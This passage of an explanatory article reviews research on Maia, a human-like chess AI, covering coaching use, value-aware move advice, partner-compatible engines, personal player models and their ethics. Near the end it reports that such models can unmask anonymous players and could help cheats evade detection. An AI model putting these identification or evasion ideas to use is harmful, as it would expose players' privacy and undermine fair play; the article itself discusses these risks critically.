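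Hoang warns that Maia is weaker in moves 1 to 10, where its choices often reflect habit more than opening theory. This partly helps in finding gaps, since a player needs answers to the moves opponents actually choose. But Maia can also play odd early pawn moves that people wouldn't, which is a more serious problem. Hoang therefore uses Lichess's statistics for the first five moves on each side in practice games, and recommends them for the early part of the gap search too.

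Hoang blames the odd moves on the starting position, which offers the network few patterns. The training data may explain them better. Maia Chess wrote in 2020 that the team built Maia-1's training sets the same way as its test sets, which leave out the first five moves by each side. If Maia-2's training also left out those moves, the network has had little practice with these early positions.

### Coaches

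The website calls Maia ideal for training "and even coaching", but accounts from coaches are scarce, and none by a named coach has been found. The closest is a reply in a Lichess forum thread, *Can I play someone and also have a button to call up*. The poster, who mentions having students, had looked for an opponent at their level that wouldn't quit or rage as people sometimes do. The poster advised having the student play an unrated game against maia1 or maia9 while the teacher watches alongside, without interrupting, to see what the student needs to work on.

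In this arrangement Maia provides the game and the human teaches. Tang and colleagues likewise caution that Maia-2 can't currently replace skilled human tutors and coaches. The post gives no results, and the person who asked for help replied only that trying Maia was on their list.

### The best move for an imperfect player

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, recommends learning from Leela Odds, an engine very different from Maia. This version of Leela plays to beat people despite starting without some of its pieces, and it wins by setting problems that they fail to solve. In *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, Cohen admits that he struggles against it even with two extra rooks.

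Cohen objects that Stockfish's evaluations assume superhuman play from both sides, whereas a player wants to know which move gives them the best chance against their actual opponent. Cohen's rule is to play the move after which Leela Odds rates its own chances lowest. A training tool could show these ratings for every legal move. A good move might raise the player's chances only from one in ten quadrillion to one in a quadrillion, but the tenfold improvement would still be informative. Cohen knew of nobody building such a tool and offers no data on whether the rule works. The rule may also fail in lost positions, where the player should be the one setting traps.

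Leela Odds is good for practising how to convert a big advantage against a tricky opponent. It is a poor model of the people a club player usually meets, and Maia is a better one. Stockfish is still the engine to use for checking whether a tactic works.

One can also use a Maia-style model to answer Cohen's question. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained one on 256 million Lichess positions, with the players' ratings as an input. For each legal move a in a position s, the model estimates Q_H(s, a), the expected result if the player makes that move and both sides then play as people of that rating would, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The method recommends the move with the highest Q_H. Stockfish in effect maximises the expected result under perfect play.

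The move Stockfish rates highest can be a poor practical choice for a human player. For example, a sacrifice might win by force only if the player finds four difficult moves in a row, with a 70% chance of finding each. The player would succeed about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A quieter move that wins 60% of games between such players is better advice, even though Stockfish rates the sacrifice higher.

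In simulations from random positions, one such recommendation helped 800-rated players win over 2% more games than one from Stockfish did. For 2400-rated players, the gain was about 0.3%. Stockfish's advice became better when the program gave advice often enough, because the player's follow-up moves were then no longer like a person's.

Narayanan and colleagues also tested the method on 20 people from local chess clubs, who played 600 blitz games. Each game began just after a move from the new method, Stockfish or the model's prediction of human play. Below a rating of 2000, the new method's moves led to significantly better results than moves from the other two, with a gap of more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level. Among the strongest players, they did no better than Stockfish's.

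These gaps are much larger than a player would see in ordinary games, because the researchers picked positions where the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points and had participants play against the model itself. Still, the result is good evidence that the strongest move can be bad advice for a weaker player during a game. The study did not test whether anyone played better afterwards.

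### Does training with Maia work?

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether training with Maia improves a player's results. Tang and colleagues ran a randomised test on Lichess, but it measured rematches, which indicate enjoyment more than learning.

The closest evidence concerns much older machines. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares tournament players from 1970 to 2000 in Western Europe, where home chess computers went on sale in 1977, and the Soviet Union, where they stayed practically unavailable until 1989. Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. The gain was larger for players weaker than the best available computer and for those in countries with few chess events, who had fewer human training partners.

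The study measures whether computers were on sale where a player lived, not whether the player used one, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. It also gives inconsistent figures for the number of players in its data, more than 50,000 in one passage and about 20,000 in another. The comparison is fairly convincing, because the gap between the regions opened after 1977 and closed again after 1989.

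Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to chess computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, presumably because the machines rarely made the careless mistakes that people do. They suggest that a training program would teach more if it sometimes showed human-like flaws.

Maia seems well suited to practice in punishing the odd mistakes of real opponents, but the way a bot chooses its moves matters. Gaessler and Piezunka have in mind idiosyncratic mistakes, caused by tiredness or a lapse of concentration. A bot that always plays the most likely move leaves out most of these, so a player would get better practice against a Maia that samples its moves.

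## What Anderson and his collaborators say about AI that plays like people

Maia grew out of a conversation between Anderson, a former postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's New York lab, and Siddhartha Sen, a Microsoft researcher who shared his love of chess. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Maia*, the two wondered whether people could get more from chess AI than constant defeats and unexplained advice. They thought an AI that understood how people play might show them how to improve.

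### The case for modelling people

In a project description quoted in blogTO's *Toronto scientists help create AI-powered bot that can play chess* (2021), CSSLab wrote that AI systems often approach problems differently from people and so "may be uninterpretable and hard to learn from". The lab therefore set out to model each decision a person makes, instead of matching only the overall results, as a weakened engine does at best.

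In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, Anderson conjectured that if the team "captured human style, human ability, and crucially, human errors", the resulting AI might be much easier to learn from and play with. In The Next Web's *This AI chess engine aims to help human players* (2021), he said that Maia had established which mistakes are typical of players at each level. He concluded that people should work on some mistakes and probably leave others alone "because they are still too difficult". More generally, he told the university, he hoped to show that AI is easier to work with and learn from when its designers plan for human interaction and improvement.

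Jon Kleinberg, the Cornell computer scientist who co-wrote the Maia-1 paper, is interested in chess mainly as a model organism. He told Cornell's news service that geneticists often care less about the fruit fly than about what it lets them study, and that AI researchers use chess in the same way because it is "a self-contained world you can explore". He also told The Next Web that chess offers a chance at "understanding human skill through the lens of super-intelligent AI".

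People can learn from chess systems that don't play like humans, so the claim that they learn little from alien systems is too strong. Gaessler and Piezunka found that early chess computers, which hardly played like people, raised players' ratings. Anderson's group also cites a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess knowledge from AlphaZero that went beyond what humans knew and taught it to people. Modelling human play may still make learning easier, especially for ordinary players.

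Anderson's inference from players' typical mistakes to the lessons that would suit them also needs evidence. In BBC Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, complains more broadly that many AI researchers concentrate on accuracy and don't properly assess whether students benefit.

### Strong partners that weaker players can follow

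A program that imitates a weak player can't also show that player much better chess. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* instead aims for a strong program whose moves a weaker partner can follow up. If the partner takes over from the program, they should still be able to play the position well. An ordinary engine may leave its partner in a position with only one good continuation, which the partner won't find.

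The researchers tested this with teams that paired a strong senior program with a weak junior, Maia's 1100 network. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate plays it, and the two can't consult. In the other version, Hand and Brain, the senior is the brain and Maia is the hand. The opposing team had Leela as its senior and the same Maia network as its junior.

They built three kinds of senior:

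- Tree adds search to Maia, so it looks ahead through moves that a weak player would be likely to make.
- Attuned is a version of Leela that received further training on games between mixed teams.
- Expector simulates the players who might move next and picks the move with the best average result.

In the tag-team game, Expector looks two half-moves ahead. A coin flip will decide who makes each of them, which gives four equally likely combinations. It chooses the move m that maximises

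¼ · Σ_s w(m, s),

where s is one of the four combinations and w(m, s) is the team's chance of winning after that move and those two half-moves. A brilliant move scores poorly if it works only when the senior gets the next turn.

All three seniors beat Leela's team in both versions, counting a draw as half a win. Expector did best in the tag-team game, with 66.5% of the points, and Tree did best in Hand and Brain, with about 60%. But in one-on-one chess against Leela, the tag-team Expector scored only 14% and Tree 0.5%. A plain Maia network in the senior's role lost to Leela's team, so being weaker and closer to Maia did not alone explain the seniors' success.

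In the tag-team games, Expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's junior lost an average of 3.37 points per move, while the opposing junior lost 4.21, so Expector's team lost less overall.

Some of that advantage came from tricking the opposing junior instead of helping the partner. In Hand and Brain, Tree's choice of piece made its own partner's moves slightly worse on average, but it won by causing the opponents larger problems. That is useful in a team game, but it weakens the researchers' conclusion that their programs play "more intelligibly" to weaker partners. A coach wants the student to understand the position, and a student could win more games with Tree without understanding anything better.

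The programs also depended on a reasonable model of the partner. Expector still did well when the juniors were models of 23 individual Lichess players and it could predict their moves only with the nearest general Maia network. Its median score was 53.3%, and it won clearly with 18 of the 23. Programs designed for Maia lost when their junior was a weakened Stockfish of similar strength. So Maia is useful here as a stand-in for the human partner, while the senior plays quite differently. The researchers left tests with human players to future work.

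### One architecture for several purposes

Monroe and colleagues argue in *Chessformer* that one kind of network can now serve for strong play, human-like play and interpretability (working out what a network is doing). They used this design in both Maia-3 and Leela, and report that Leela gained over 100 Elo points and had tournament victories over Stockfish. Because each token stands for a square, researchers can also trace the network's activity to particular squares. Monroe's team found features that correspond to familiar ideas such as forks and pins.

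In his Lichess post, Anderson sums this up as "Now you can just use Chessformer for everything." That is true of the architecture, but not of any single trained model. Maia-3 learned from human games and Leela's network from engine games, so a user still has to choose between the likely human move and the strong one. Anderson also says that the 100-point gain applies with search turned off, which the paper's summary leaves out.

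His claim that Maia-3 sees boards "similarly to how we see them" also goes further than the evidence. A researcher can see which squares influence a prediction, which helps in building teaching tools. That doesn't mean the network thinks about those squares as a player would, or that a beginner would find its internal activity informative.

By this time Anderson was presenting Maia more as something to build on than as an opponent. He wrote that the Lichess bots were "here to stay" but that the models behind them "can do so much more". His examples included coaching aids, new kinds of tactics puzzles and measures of how difficult a position is. The stated purpose is much the same as in 2021, but the team now expects outside developers to do more of the work.

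### Models of particular players

In 2021, Anderson told the University of Toronto that the team was developing a Maia that plays like one particular person rather than like a rating group. It could point out mistakes that the person makes often enough for the model to predict them correctly.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build a model of a single player by continuing to train the 1900 network on that player's games, a process called fine-tuning. For 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games each, the personal models predicted moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general Maia. The method needs many games. With 5,000 per player, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.0%, but with 1,000 it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the network fitted the small sample too closely.

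The researchers propose using these models for teaching by finding blunders to which the personal model assigns a higher probability than the general Maia does. The player tends to make these mistakes and similar players tend to avoid them, so they should be fixable. This is a better criterion than predictability alone, although the researchers did not test whether studying positions chosen this way helps anyone.

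The same models can also identify people. Given a set of games by an unknown player, the researchers ran all 400 personal models on them and named the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. In July 2021 the team reported on the Microsoft Research blog that this picked the right player 86% of the time from 10 games and 98% from 100. Random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time. The full paper shows how much depends on the opening:

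| Games available | All moves | Without the first 10 half-moves | Without the first 30 half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

With few games, a player's favourite openings identify them. Over 100 games, their later decisions identify them nearly as well. Blunders alone identified the player 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than all moves together.

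A small difference in accuracy can single out one person because it adds up over many moves. The researchers show that, if moves are independent, the right model will come first among n players with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of moves m satisfies

m > (24/ε²) · (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

Here ε is the model's relative advantage on its own player. If a model correctly predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of other players' moves, ε is 0.1. In that case, about 19,900 moves are enough for 400 players and 90% certainty. This guarantee is cautious, and in practice 100 games, with a few thousand moves by the player, were plenty.

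*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a separate system that the group built only to identify players, and discusses its ethics. Its accuracy was also 86%, against 28% for a method without AI. "We didn't quite believe the results," said Reid McIlroy-Young, then a student in Anderson's lab, in a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Unmasks Anonymous Chess Players, Posing Privacy Risks*. He thought a modified version could identify poker players. The researchers said that, with the right data, similar systems could in theory recognise people by how they drive or when and where they use their phones.

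### Twenty games instead of 5,000

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Maia4All, which builds on Maia-2 and needs about 20 games to imitate a player. It first learns from players with long records across 11 rating levels, called prototypes, and represents each one by a list of numbers. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and blends their lists into a starting point. Training then adjusts only the new player's list.

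With 20 games, accuracy rose from Maia-2's 51.5% to 53.2%. The older method needed 5,000 games for about the same gain, so the claim of a 250-fold saving in data is fair, though the older method gained more with tens of thousands of games. Fine-tuning Maia-2 directly on 20 games added less than half a percentage point.

Players also became easier to identify. From about 20 games, the matching network named the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, even without the first ten half-moves. But the candidates were prototypes, players whose long records the network had already trained on. Someone trying to identify the person behind an anonymous account would therefore need only a few games from the account, but many from that person.

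The group has shared the code for its first fine-tuning method and anonymised the players it modelled. It does not appear to have released personal models as public bots or as a service, and Anderson's list of Maia-3's features doesn't include them. It is also unclear how Maia-3 would support them. Tang and colleagues avoided building on Allie partly because it represents a player's rating as a blend of "weak" and "strong", which they thought might be inadequate for modelling individual style. Maia-3 uses the same representation. Monroe and colleagues say this leaves room for modelling individuals, but they have not reported trying it.

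### The ethics of copying someone

In *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), the group examined the risks of simulating specific people. They define a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate that person in new situations. They distinguish four roles: the target, whom the model imitates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who plays or talks with it. One person can fill several roles. For example, a chess player who builds a model of next week's opponent and practises against it is the creator, operator and interactor, while the opponent is the target and may not know the model exists.

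Serious players already study their opponents' published games. With a model of an opponent, a player could also try a move, see the likely reply, take the move back and try another. They could even use a superhuman engine to find weaknesses in the model that no person would think to look for. The researchers expect models to generalise from past games better than people do, but they call it "an open empirical question" whether playing against one works better than traditional preparation.

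If it does, fairness becomes a problem when only one player has a model. Consent is harder to settle, because the opponent's games are public but making them public isn't obviously the same as agreeing to become a practice partner. The paper compares this with rehearsing a job interview or a first date on a model of the other person, which could expose private facts and make manipulation easier. Chess is a milder case, since players expect their opponents to prepare and a model of someone's moves reveals much less about them.

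Mimetic models can also take a person's place. An organiser who couldn't get Magnus Carlsen for an online tournament might enter a model of him, which could reduce what people will pay for Carlsen himself. A coach might use a model of themselves to play many students at once and charge less for those games. The coach has consented, but students should still know whether they are playing the coach or the model.

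Deception is the most obvious danger, but the researchers stress that many others remain when everyone knows which player is a model. Greater accuracy can make some harms worse. People may blame the person being imitated for a convincing model's mistakes, whereas they dismiss a poor imitation's odd behaviour as a software fault. The researchers end the paper by calling for closer study of particular domains, and they propose no rules for chess.

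### How far the warnings reach the public bots

Each public bot imitates a rating group rather than an individual, so it is not a mimetic model by this definition. Its bad moves don't harm any particular person's reputation, and nobody can use it to rehearse against a named opponent. Lichess labels the bots as programs, so their opponents aren't deceived. Anyone can play against Maia or download it, so access is much more equal than it would be for a private model of a rival.

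The downloadable models are harder to control. The personal models started from the 1900 network, and the fine-tuning code is public, so someone with the skills could build a model of an opponent from that person's Lichess games. Someone playing on an ordinary account can also get move suggestions from a downloaded Maia.

The group has addressed cheating briefly. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues say that personal models wouldn't help a cheat find better moves than a normal engine does, but "could be used to circumvent cheating detection systems". They add that the incentive to cheat with them is not much greater than with the general Maia models. This is only partly reassuring, because those models are already available and carry a similar risk. Moves typical of a 1900-rated player would often be enough to help a 1200-rated player win more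 games, and would probably look less suspicious than Stockfish's. The paper also predates Maia-3, which lets users choose ratings up to 2600.
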